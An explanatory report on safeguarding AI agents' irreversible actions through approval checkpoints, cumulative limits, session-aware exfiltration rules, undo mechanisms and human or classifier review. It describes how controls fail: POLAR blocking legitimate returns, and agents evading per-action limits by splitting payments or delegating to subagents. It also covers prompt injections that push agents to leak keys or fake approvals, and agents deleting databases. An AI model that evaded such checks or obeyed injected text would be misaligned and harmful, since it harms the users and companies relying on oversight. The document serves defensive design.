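Its developers give every type of action one of three labels. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the harness requires the user's approval. Scrolling is "never irreversible", so it runs without approval. For "maybe irreversible" actions, such as clicking a button, a separate model uses the proposed action and the session history to determine whether the user must approve it.

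Under its instructions, the model should require approval for any action that could affect data, privacy, other people, or someone's safety or security, or that could make changes that are permanent or complicated to undo. For example, submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase need approval, but typing an ordinary query into a search engine doesn't. In unclear cases, the model should ask.

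This division of work is sensible because the model adds time and expense only when an action's type doesn't show whether it can be undone, and the model can use the button's text and the user's original request to decide. It still depends on the developer's labels, because the model never receives an action labelled "never irreversible" and so can't correct a mistake in that label. Even scrolling can have an irreversible effect, since in some messaging services scrolling to a message tells the sender that the user has read it.

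A "yes" also doesn't show how serious the action is, because it can mean that the action is permanent, that it's harmful or just that the model was unsure. It is enough to decide whether to pause, but not whether to ask the user first or notify them afterwards.

Mozannar's group didn't measure how often the model is right. They had 12 people try Magentic-UI, and six found it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which takes one click to reverse. This suggests that the system errs on the side of asking, as it is instructed to. Participants still wanted to approve payments, and two preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. The researchers also ran 24 attack scenarios, such as a web page with hidden instructions to leak a private key, and none succeeded. But the user also had to approve the agent's plans, and the agent worked in a sandbox that contained no keys.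 In some scenarios the agent got approval to read a secret file and failed because the file wasn't there. The test therefore supports the system as a whole rather than the model alone.

Yao and colleagues give a rough idea of what that rate could be under good conditions. Two models read the code of 366 tools and decided whether each was destructive, and a third model settled disagreements. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were confident about 56 of their labels, and 51 of those matched the models' labels. The models had labelled the other five tools destructive, but the people considered the tools' actions, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless.

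A model at a checkpoint works under worse conditions, because it has to judge a single call in moments, usually without the tool's source code. The history it reads may also include text from an attacker, such as a note on a web page claiming that the owner has already approved the purchase. Five overly cautious mistakes are reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out dangerous ones. The model in Magentic-UI at least decides only whether a person should review the action. A classifier that gives permission in the person's place raises further problems, which "Letting a program decide" covers.

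### Searching for a way back

The most demanding method is to look for the steps that would undo a call. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a program that does this before every call that would change something. It relies on a person, called the curator, to write down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. It also keeps a record of the current state, which it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the agent's past calls. The program then works backwards through the proposed calls, looking for a way to undo each one.

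The curator can use five types of relation, and each gives a step a score between 0 and 1.

| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool puts back exactly what this one changed | *w* |
| Reversible within a limit | The tool can reverse its own change while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool reverses most of the change at a cost, such as a fee | *w* × (1 − *l*) |
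| Consumption | The call uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| External effect | The call sends something out or hands the matter to a person | 0 |

Here *w* is the curator's confidence in the entry, and *l* is a fixed weight for the type of loss. The score of a whole undo sequence π is the score of its weakest step *u*:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

POLAR refuses the calls if this score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence.

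Suppose an airline's agent is about to add a bag to a booking and move the passenger to a later flight, for which the passenger pays a fare difference. The bag can be removed while the booking exists, and the curator has given that entry a confidence of 0.99, so adding the bag scores 0.99. Moving the passenger back has a confidence of 0.95, and the lost fare difference has a weight of 0.10, so the flight change scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The sequence scores min(0.99, 0.855) = 0.855, and POLAR allows both calls. If the curator had set the weight at 0.20, the flight change would score 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and POLAR would refuse. It would also refuse if the same turn also included emailing the passenger a travel voucher, because that step scores 0. In both cases the log would record which step caused the refusal.

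The score is less precise than it looks. A score of 0.855 doesn't mean that the undo works 85.5% of the time. The weight depends on the type of loss, not the amount, so a fare difference of ten euros scores the same as one of a thousand. Because the score is taken from the weakest step, it also doesn't reflect the number of steps, which is a problem for long sequences ("Counting small steps as one large action").

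Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with six models as agents and 150 attempted runs for each pair of model and domain. Mean reward, which the benchmark gives for completing a task correctly, rose in 8 of the 18 pairs. The clearest gains were in the airline domain, where four of the weaker agents improved by 0.11 to 0.18. The two strongest agents mostly did worse. Qwen3.5-27B lost reward in all three domains, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop domain. Even these two are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so there is little reason to expect gains for a current leading model from these results.

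The losses at the shop probably occurred because customers often want to return delivered items and POLAR refused those returns, including 150 attempted by gpt-oss-120B. It refused them because the curator's list marks a return as having an external effect, and the action scores 0.

The search may have contributed little even to the gains. The airline's tools have no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change when Kang and colleagues limited it to exact inverses. Reward rose by 0.087 with this restriction and by 0.080 with the full method, each measured against its own baseline. This may be because some tasks go best when a weak agent leaves the booking unchanged. A checker adapted from earlier research, in which a model reviewed each proposed change, scored higher than POLAR in 10 of the 18 pairs and lower in 8.

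These results don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. It refused calls 1,745 times in these runs, but nobody labelled which calls would have done damage, and the log doesn't distinguish a refusal that prevented harm from one that blocked a legitimate return. The researchers also never ran the undo sequences to check whether they worked. If the curator records that cancelling reverses a booking but forgets that the booking also triggers an email to another company, POLAR can approve a call that nobody can fully undo.

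The undo sequence may be more useful to a reviewer than to an automatic gate. POLAR has a setting that asks the user to confirm an action instead of refusing it, which would suit a customer who wants to return a kettle. Kang and colleagues had no reliable results for this setting. A confirmation request that showed the steps for reversing the action, or the step that couldn't be reversed, would give the person something specific to check.

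## Counting small steps as one large action

A checkpoint can grade every call correctly and still miss harm that several calls cause together. Many small payments or deletions can add up to a large one. An agent can read private data in one call and send something out in another. It can also hand parts of a job to several agents, each of which does too little to trigger a pause. This can happen without bad intent, because an agent that works through a list one item at a time is already splitting the job.

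### Thirty payments of $49

Suppose a company lets its agent pay up to $500 without asking, and the agent is working through a spreadsheet of refunds. It makes thirty payments of $49, a total of $1,470, without pausing for approval. If the spreadsheet is wrong, the company has lost nearly three times the limit it set.

The remedy is a cumulative limit, which applies to the total of many actions. Before each payment, the harness adds the proposed amount to what the agent has already paid, and it pauses the payment if the total exceeds the limit. With a limit of $500, ten payments bring the total to $490, and the eleventh would bring it to $539, so the harness pauses the eleventh. If the harness compared only the earlier payments with the limit, the eleventh would go through and the twelfth would be paused.

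The rule for when a pause is worth its cost, p × d × L > c, gives the wrong answer here if the company applies it to each payment separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the spreadsheet is wrong, the reviewer catches 89% of mistakes, and a pause costs $2. A pause before a single payment prevents an average loss of $0.44 (0.01 × 0.89 × $49), so the company would make all thirty payments without pausing. But the payments all depend on the same spreadsheet, so if one is wrong, they are probably all wrong. A single pause before the whole batch would prevent an average loss of about $13 (0.01 × 0.89 × $1,470). A pause before the eleventh payment can still save the last twenty, and prevents an average loss of about $8.70.

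A cumulative limit caps the loss but doesn't prevent it. In this example, $490 is lost before anyone checks.

The company also has to decide what happens to the total after an approval. If it keeps accumulating, every remaining payment pauses too, and the reviewer will soon approve them by reflex. If it resets to zero, the next pause comes at the twenty-second payment, and the whole run has two pauses. Either way, a prompt that reads "Pay $49?" makes the eleventh payment look as harmless as the first. A useful prompt would give the total so far, the source of the amounts and the number of payments still to come.

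For deletions, the total should count files or records, because the number of calls can overstate or understate how much is deleted. Under a limit on calls, the clean-up script that deleted about 55,550 files might have counted as a single deletion.

### Scoring a sequence by its weakest step

POLAR, the program that searches for a way to undo an agent's calls, has the same flaw as the $500 threshold. Kang and colleagues score a sequence by its weakest step and allow it if the score is at least 0.80. If every step scores 0.95, the sequence scores 0.95 whether it has one step or a hundred. Multiplying the scores gives a different answer:

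0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815, but 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

The product falls below the threshold at the fifth step, and by the thirtieth it is about 0.21.

The right calculation depends on how the steps fail. Suppose a score is the chance that one undo step works. If the steps fail independently, the chance that the whole undo works is the product of the scores. If they all depend on the same backup server, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance is then that of the weakest step. The chance can never be higher than that, so the minimum is the most optimistic score for a sequence. The most pessimistic score is 1 minus the sum of the chances of failure. For five steps that each have a 0.05 chance of failing, that is 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75. This calculation doesn't assume independence, so it is a sensible choice for a cautious checkpoint.

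The objection applies even though POLAR's scores are not really probabilities, because it holds for losses too. If each of five steps can be undone for a fee, undoing all five means paying five fees, but the weakest step's score reflects only one.

A drawback of the product is that any long enough run fails. At 0.99 per step, the product falls below 0.80 at the twenty-third step, even if the agent is doing ordinary work that is easy to reverse.

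### Older rules against splitting

Regulators dealt with split transactions long before AI agents existed. In the United States, a bank must report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the Treasury. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the eCFR, an unofficial online edition of federal regulations, requires the bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that either cash in or cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. This applies whatever the customer's reasons for splitting the money. The bank must combine transactions across all its domestic branches and count weekend deposits towards the next business day. Because the bank files a report and does not hold the money, this is monitoring rather than a checkpoint, but a checkpoint can add up small steps in the same way.

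A second rule covers deliberate splitting, which US law calls structuring. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, for breaking up transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring* explains that since the law changed in 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only that purpose, and no longer that the defendant acted wilfully.

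The ban on structuring extends well beyond the daily total. The FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council of US bank regulators, quotes a definition that covers any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by one person or several together. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling from the Treasury's financial crimes unit, applies the definition to a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on each of several days. The bank does not add these deposits together for the cash report, because they fall on different business days, but they are still structuring if the customer's aim is to avoid the report. That aim is hard to establish. According to the FFIEC, a bank that receives $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday should not assume structuring, and may need to look into the customer's history.

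The ban on splitting covers gaps left by the mechanical daily total, but applying it requires judging intent. Only the daily total carries over well to agents. The prospect of prison deters people from splitting, but for an agent the ban is just another instruction in a prompt, which it may lose or ignore. Intent is also a poor test for software that does things one at a time by default.

European rules on public contracts offer a better test. Public bodies in the EU must put large purchases through a regulated competition. For 2026 and 2027, the European Commission has set the thresholds at 140,000 euros for goods and most services that central government buys, 216,000 euros for those that other public bodies buy, and 5,404,000 euros for building works. A public body may not split a purchase if the effect is to bring it under the threshold, unless it has objective reasons. A city that orders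 300,000 euros' worth of laptops in three lots of 100,000 euros must therefore run the full procedure or justify the split, and nobody needs to prove what its officials intended. When a public body delegates buying to its departments, their purchases still count together, except where a department is independently responsible for its own.

The EU's payment rules come closest to a checkpoint, because they govern a pause before money moves. A payer normally has to pass "strong customer authentication" by giving two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), in its consolidated text of September 2023, lets the payment provider skip this for an online payment of up to 30 euros, but only if the payer's earlier online payments since the last strong authentication total no more than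 100 euros or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are 50 euros, 150 euros and five payments.

A provider has to satisfy only one of the two conditions, on the total or on the number, and the choice affects when authentication is required. Both conditions refer to earlier payments, so on a literal reading each allows one payment more than the figure suggests. For a series of 30-euro payments, the limit on the total requires authentication at the fifth payment and the limit on the number at the seventh. For 1-euro payments, the limit on the number still applies at the seventh, but the limit on the total allows about a hundred. A company can apply both limits to its agent and have it pause at whichever comes first. The limit on the number is more useful when each action does some harm whatever its size, as a message to a stranger can.

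### Remembering what the agent has read

A running total doesn't help when the steps are of different kinds, such as reading a customer's file and then sending a message that contains it. These cases need a session-aware rule, which considers what the agent has already read. Waghmare and Sufi, for example, built a rule that pauses the agent before outgoing calls once it has read any data.

They tested it by replaying 2,158 runs recorded by other researchers and counting the points where each of several rules would have paused the agent. Of these runs, 1,046 came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which some of the material contains instructions planted by an attacker. The other 1,112 came from the simulated airline, shop and phone company that Kang's group also used. The agent in every run was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind the models of late 2026. Attackers had planted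 instructions in 949 runs and reached their goal in 47. In 29 of those 47, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the call that carried out the attack.

| Rule | Attack calls paused, of 29 | Pauses in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only before high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause before every call that changes something (read/write rule) | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware rule, with fetching a web page as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
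| Session-aware rule, with fetching a web page as a possible way out | 29 | 1,904 |
| Earlier version that pauses before every web visit | 29 | 1,911 |

Waghmare and Sufi's session-aware rule caught eleven more attacks than the read/write rule and paused nine more times, but the extra catches depend on how it classifies fetching a web page. All eleven come from one of AgentDojo's environments, a simulated version of the messaging service Slack. The read/write rule counts a fetch as reading because it changes nothing. But a fetch also sends a request to whoever runs the site, which can disclose information, so the session-aware rule counts it as a possible way for data to leave. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetches as ordinary reading, the session-aware rule caught 18 attacks, the same as the read/write rule.

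The last row of the table suggests that memory added little. A rule that paused before every web visit, regardless of what the agent had read, also caught all 29 attacks. Remembering the session avoided seven pauses out of 1,911. The replay is decent evidence for treating web access as a way for data to leave, but very weak evidence for keeping a record of reads. Such a record should be more useful for an agent that visits many pages before it opens anything private, because a rule without memory would pause at each page.

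The total of nine extra pauses also understates how disruptive the session-aware rule can be. The simulated airline, shop and phone company account for 1,819 of the read/write rule's 1,895 pauses, and the session-aware rule made no difference there. In the 21 harmless Slack runs, pauses rose 38%, from 34 to 47, while in AgentDojo's simulated workspace they fell from 28 to 24. A company whose agent reads messages and follows links all day would probably see an increase closer to the one in Slack.

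The 29 attacks, all of which were caught, are a small sample that leaves out 18 successful attacks Waghmare and Sufi could not tie to a particular call. Even if the 29 were a random sample of attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence). A pause also only gives a reviewer the chance to refuse, and the replay continued after each one, so it did not test whether a reviewer would have noticed anything wrong with the request.

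### Approving a batch, a chain or a handover

Sometimes the harness can present the small steps to the reviewer as one action. Under the EU's payment rules, a payer can approve a batch of online payments together. The European Commission requires the authentication code for the batch to be specific to the total amount and the named payees, so the code stops working if an amount or a payee changes. The agent with the spreadsheet could similarly send the reviewer one request for thirty refunds totalling $1,470, with the list attached, before any money leaves the account. This works only when the full list of payments is available in advance, as it is with a spreadsheet but not when customers write in one at a time.

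Shell commands need similar treatment, because an agent can join several on one line, or write a script in one call and run it in another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an approval classifier that is instructed to judge joined commands as one action and, when the agent runs a file it has written, to judge the file's contents. A human reviewer needs the same information, so a request to run `cleanup.sh` should include the text of the script.

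Delegation can get around a cumulative limit even when every agent has one. Suppose the agent divides the spreadsheet among three subagents, with ten rows each, and each subagent pays $490. If each has its own limit of $500, none of them pauses, and the company again pays $1,470 without review. The subagents need to share one total, and the program that holds the payment key is a good place to keep it because all their payments have to pass through it. That program should also reserve each amount before the payment goes out. Otherwise, if three subagents check the total at the same moment, each may find room for its payment when there is room for only one.

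The European Banking Authority answers a similar question about family accounts in *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*. It says that people who act for an account holder don't get separate limits, but that the provider must calculate the limits separately for each payment instrument, so two cards on the same account have two counts. A company that gives each of its agents a separate card number would therefore need to keep its own total across the cards.

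The record of what an agent has read raises the same problem. If one agent reads a customer's file and passes the contents to a second agent, the second may have an empty record and be free to send messages. Agents therefore have to include the record both when they hand over work and when they return results.

Anthropic runs a classifier when the main agent delegates a task to a subagent and again when the subagent finishes. The first check decides whether the user wanted the task done. The subagent's own checks can't determine this because the main agent's instructions look like the user's request to the subagent. The second check reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read misled it. The first check can block the task, but the second only attaches a warning to the results. That is too late to stop a payment the subagent has already made, so the harness also has to check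 each of the subagent's calls.

Refusals are worth counting as well. One refused call may be an honest mistake, but a long series suggests that the agent keeps trying to get the same result in other ways. Anthropic's harness stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks a person, or ends the run if there is nobody to ask. The EU's payment rules similarly require a provider to block access after at most five failed authentication attempts in a row.

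### Time windows

Every cumulative limit needs a period over which to count, and no single period suits every case. US law uses two for the same $10,000 threshold. Banks add up a customer's cash over one business day, while under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) other businesses must add up related cash payments over 12 months.

Suppose the agent makes its thirty mistaken payments of $49 at a rate of one a day. The daily total stays well below $500. A limit of $500 a month would pause the payment on the eleventh day, but it would be useless to a company whose correct refunds come to $100 a day, because those alone would exceed it on the sixth day of every month. That company might choose a limit of $4,000 a month, which leaves some room above its usual $3,000. With the mistaken $49 added each day, the total passes $4,000 on the 27th day, when the company has already lost about $1,300.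 Slow losses are hard to catch with a total that mixes them with ordinary spending. Separate totals for each payee or type of payment would make them easier to catch.

The window also needs a sensible starting point. If the total resets at midnight, a job that runs from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. gets two days' allowance. A limit on the total for the past 24 hours, recalculated at each payment, avoids this.

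### Totals across sessions and accounts

If the harness keeps the total in the session, every new session starts from zero, so the total should belong to the account or the user. The record of reads is harder to carry over. An agent may save what it has read in a note, and a later session may open that note with no sign of where the contents came from. The harness could mark the note as private when the agent writes it, but the mark is easily lost when another program copies or summarises the text.

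Transactions spread across accounts at different institutions are even harder to add up. A US bank adds up a customer's cash transactions across its own branches but not across other banks, so no single bank has the customer's full total. A company, by contrast, owns all its agents' accounts, so it can add up their payments in its own books. If it updates the books only overnight, it can send an alert the next morning but can't pause the payments before they go through.

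A shared total can also let one agent hold up the others. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up the day's allowance, every other agent's payments pause, including urgent ones. A smaller limit for each agent, beneath the shared one, reduces this risk.

### More false alarms

Adding up small actions inevitably stops some legitimate work, and US cash reports show how large the burden can become. In a letter described by the law firm Orrick (2026), two members of Congress said that about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity were filed in 2025. They also cited a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of cash reports. An unread report is not quite a false alarm, since the duty to report may deter some criminals and investigators may search the records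 years later, but banks still have to prepare every report.

Part of the burden comes from leaving the threshold at $10,000 for more than 50 years while inflation has pushed more ordinary transactions above it. In July 2026 lawmakers from both parties were pressing FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*, 2026). An agent's limit can go out of date much faster. If the shop doubles its sales in a year, a daily limit that used to pause the agent only on unusual days will pause it on normal ones.

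An amount just under the limit does not by itself show splitting. FinCEN (2025), in joint answers with the main US bank regulators, told banks that amounts at or near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a report of suspicious activity. The same caution makes sense for agents, because a shop that sells a coffee machine for $499 will often refund exactly $499, and a rule that flags this will mostly interrupt honest refunds.

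Exempting familiar payments is a safer way to reduce false alarms. The EU's payment rules let a provider skip strong authentication for payees on a list that the payer has approved with strong authentication, and for every payment after the first in a series of the same amount to the same payee. A company could leave such payments out of its agent's running total. Approving the list then matters much more than approving any one payment, because if the list has the wrong account number for a supplier, the agent will pay the wrong account every month without stopping for approval.

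## Making an action undoable instead of asking

Designers can change the system so that an agent acts immediately and a person can undo the action later, instead of using lists, grades or running totals to decide when to interrupt someone. Zhai and colleagues argue that only changing the tools can make actions easier to undo, because even a much better model can't unsend a delivered email. They suggest adding ways to compensate for an action, making actions reversible by default, and leaving irreversible steps until last.

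### Staging, snapshots and delays

Staging keeps proposed changes separate from the live system until someone accepts them. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, offers this in its dashboard. Changes such as adding a service or removing a database take effect only when the user deploys the whole batch, and the user can discard individual changes first. A person still has to approve the changes, but only once per batch and with all of them in view.

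A snapshot is a copy of the earlier state. The harness has to make it before the action, because a deletion destroys the information an undo would need. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool therefore has three parts: one saves what the undo will need, one performs the action, and one restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the database's structure and rows.

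A snapshot also has to cover everything the action changes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a programming harness that logs each change its own tools make to files, so the user can undo it with one command. The log misses changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also takes a snapshot of the project at each step and keeps it in a hidden repository.

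Soft deletion hides data and removes it for good only after a waiting period. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that Railway schedules a volume for deletion 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it deletes the data permanently. When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, this protection covered deletions made through the dashboard but not commands sent by programs. On 1 May 2026, a week after the incident, Railway (2026) announced that it now covered those commands too. Under the new rule, PocketOS itself could have cancelled the deletion.

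Emails and payments can similarly wait in an outbox, where someone can still cancel them. The wait can last a fixed time or until the agent finishes its task. *Janus* (2026) describes a system called Atomix that holds irreversible effects until the rest of the work is ready to become final. If the shop's agent finds at its last step that a kettle is out of stock, the order confirmation email has not yet gone out. A delay helps only if a later step exposes the mistake or somebody checks the outbox.

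### Compensating in reverse order

Some tasks have to change outside systems as they go along. For these, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the "saga" in 1987. A saga splits a long task into steps T₁, T₂, and so on, and pairs each step with a compensating step C₁, C₂, and so on. If the task fails after step *k*, the system runs

Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

For example, the shop's agent reserves twenty kettles for a customer, charges the customer's card and then tries to book a courier. No courier is available, so the harness refunds the card and then releases the kettles. If it released the kettles first, another customer could buy them before the first had been refunded.

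A compensating step can fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such a step is a separate operation with its own permissions and may not reverse every outside effect. If the customer has closed the card account, the refund may bounce, and a person has to resolve the problem. Developers should write the compensating steps in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a model to find the right compensating tool and its inputs, since the model can get either wrong.

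Restoring a snapshot of the agent is no substitute for a saga, because the restored agent can repeat an outside action, such as a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes this problem.

Sagas are also useful alongside checkpoints, because a refusal can leave a task half done. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history, and a security monitor rightly stops the process. The user keeps the bank history private but loses the deposit. The paper proposes attaching the compensating action to the permission itself, so that an agent allowed to pay a deposit also has a set way to recover it. This works only if the agency agrees to return deposits in such cases.

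### A file system that holds changes for review

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues presented at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference, is a layer of software between the agent and the real files on a Linux computer. It combines staging and snapshots with a few checkpoints.

When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened, but the real files stay unchanged. At the end, the user gets a list of the files that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or rejects the changes. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

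YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If a command did something unexpected, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Neither method helps once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS also has checkpoints for file access. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file's location, the type of access and the program responsible. The user can answer for that one time or turn the answer into a rule for the file or folder, so they don't have to write all the rules in advance. If nobody answers, YoloFS denies access. A rule applies whatever command the agent uses, so the agent can't get around it by switching from a file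 tool to the shell.

The researchers first tested whether agents would notice hidden damage. They prepared 11 small projects in which an ordinary command also did something destructive. In one, a program for tidying code also deleted documents. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not told to look for damage. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight.

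In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Claude noticed but took this for a normal part of deployment. YoloFS held these changes for the user to reject, so the real files were still safe. But the researchers did not test whether people would reject them, and a person might make the same mistake as Claude.

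The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a large project, a normal build can change hundreds of files, which can hide one bad deletion. But newer models may detect such damage better than Sonnet 4.6.

The second test measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code alone | Codex |
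|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Interruptions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement over Claude Code alone came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS never asked and Claude Code asked 0.8 times per task. Codex interrupted people just as rarely as YoloFS by running commands in a sandbox, but a sandbox doesn't let anyone undo a bad change to a file inside the sandbox. These counts exclude the final review of staged changes because they cover only interruptions that the agent needs to continue. That review adds little work to a session with hundreds of commands, but for a single deletion it takes as much work as a prompt.

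Staging also lists every deletion before any file is gone, which is the trial run that the developer who lost 48,000 files needed. YoloFS would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent that command over the network and YoloFS controls only files.

### One bulk deletion, two designs

A company's agent makes 1,000 bulk deletions of old records a year. On average, one is wrong and costs the company $50,000 if nobody can restore the records. The company can require approval for each deletion, at $2 for the reviewer's time, or let the deletions run and keep the records recoverable for seven days.

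The table uses the same two reviewers as before, who catch 89% and 13.6% of mistakes. It assumes that keeping the records for a week costs 50 cents per deletion, that restoring them costs $500 in work and disruption, and that someone notices 90% of mistakes within that week.

| Average per year | Prompt, better reviewer | Prompt, weaker reviewer | Seven-day recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
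| Reviewing or storage | $2,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Loss from mistakes | $5,500 | $43,200 | $5,450 |
| Total | $7,500 | $45,200 | $5,950 |

The recovery period costs much less than the weaker reviewer and slightly less than the better one. This depends mostly on how many mistakes people notice in time. The recovery period costs less than the weaker reviewer if people notice more than about 11% of mistakes, but less than the better one only if they notice more than about 87%. In the public reports that Zhong's group collected, 83% of users whose reaction was known noticed the harm immediately. If the rest didn't notice within the week, the recovery period would cost about $9,400, more than the better reviewer.

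Seven days is therefore too short for records that the company opens only for its monthly accounts. A better rule is to make the period longer than the usual gap between uses of the data.

The company can also combine a reviewer with the recovery period. If the mistakes the better reviewer misses are as easy to notice later as any others, adding that reviewer lowers the total to about $3,100. Adding the weaker reviewer raises it to about $7,200, because the prompts cost more than they save.

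### When recovery fails

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start the next month, and the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the launch moved to 2027. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. The newspaper Aftonbladet had earlier reported that the production company let an AI agent into the server and that the agent deleted the show. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work were gone, but noted that the agent's role was in dispute.

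The failed backup would have mattered just as much if an agent had deleted the show, although the incident is not evidence about agents. A company that removes a checkpoint because it has a backup should first test the backup by restoring something from it, and should repeat the test regularly.

The agent must also be unable to destroy the backup. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so those backups don't protect against a wipe. The same applies to a recycle bin that the agent can empty.

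Public reports suggest that built-in recovery tools often don't work fully. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 reports of people relying on safety and recovery features in 38 harnesses and similar systems. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Undo features worked fully in one report out of 15. For example, when one user of the programming agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved work. None of the 38 systems offered a way to compensate for an agent's actions on outside systems.

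These figures are not failure rates, because most of the reports came only from GitHub, where people write about what went wrong. They are still a good reason for a company to test its harness's undo feature before relying on it, including on files a person has since edited.

Making actions recoverable also has drawbacks. Railway charges the same rate for backups as for live storage, and soft deletion doesn't free any space on a full disk until the waiting period ends. If a customer asks the shop to erase personal data, a hidden copy remains for another week, and an intruder could still reach it. Delaying an urgent payment can cause the loss that the delay was meant to prevent.

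Finally, Bhatia and Neuman suggest that if recovery becomes cheap and reliable, developers will put less effort into checking what the user wanted. They have not tested this hypothesis, but even a small effect would matter. If the company in the example gave its agent vaguer instructions and wrong deletions rose from one to two a year, the cost of the recovery period would rise from $5,950 to $11,400. Counting restorations each month would reveal such a change.

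### Which actions still need a checkpoint

Undo works best on things the company controls, so deletions and deployments are the best candidates. Payments and messages can be undone only before they are sent, unless the recipient cooperates, and credentials are the worst candidates. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the earlier state before every destructive action, but recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

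| Action | How to make it undoable | What still needs a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Soft deletion, plus a tested backup that the agent can't reach | Permanent removal, or wiping a backup |
| Deployment | Staging, with the old version ready to return | A change to the structure of a live database, or a release that contacts customers |
| Payment | A delay before sending, or a refund agreement with a regular supplier | A payment to a new account, or one too large to risk |
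| Message | A delay of a few minutes, with someone watching the outbox | Private information, or a promise that binds the company |
| Credential | Keys that expire quickly, which limit later misuse but undo nothing | Reading a secret, or using a key that the agent found for itself |

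## Asking a person to decide

Actions that can't be made reversible, such as payments to new accounts and messages with private contents, still need a decision before they run. Usually a person makes that decision, often the one who gave the agent its task. In experiments published in 2026, people stopped from about 5% to about 76% of the actions they should have stopped. Much of that variation seems to depend on how many requests they had already answered and what information each request gave them, both of which a company can change.

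### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it announced that an approval classifier would replace permission prompts by default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

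Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a typical tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The earlier cost examples use the tester's rate for the weaker reviewer and the classifier's rate for the better one, so the better reviewer is a program rather than an unusually careful person.

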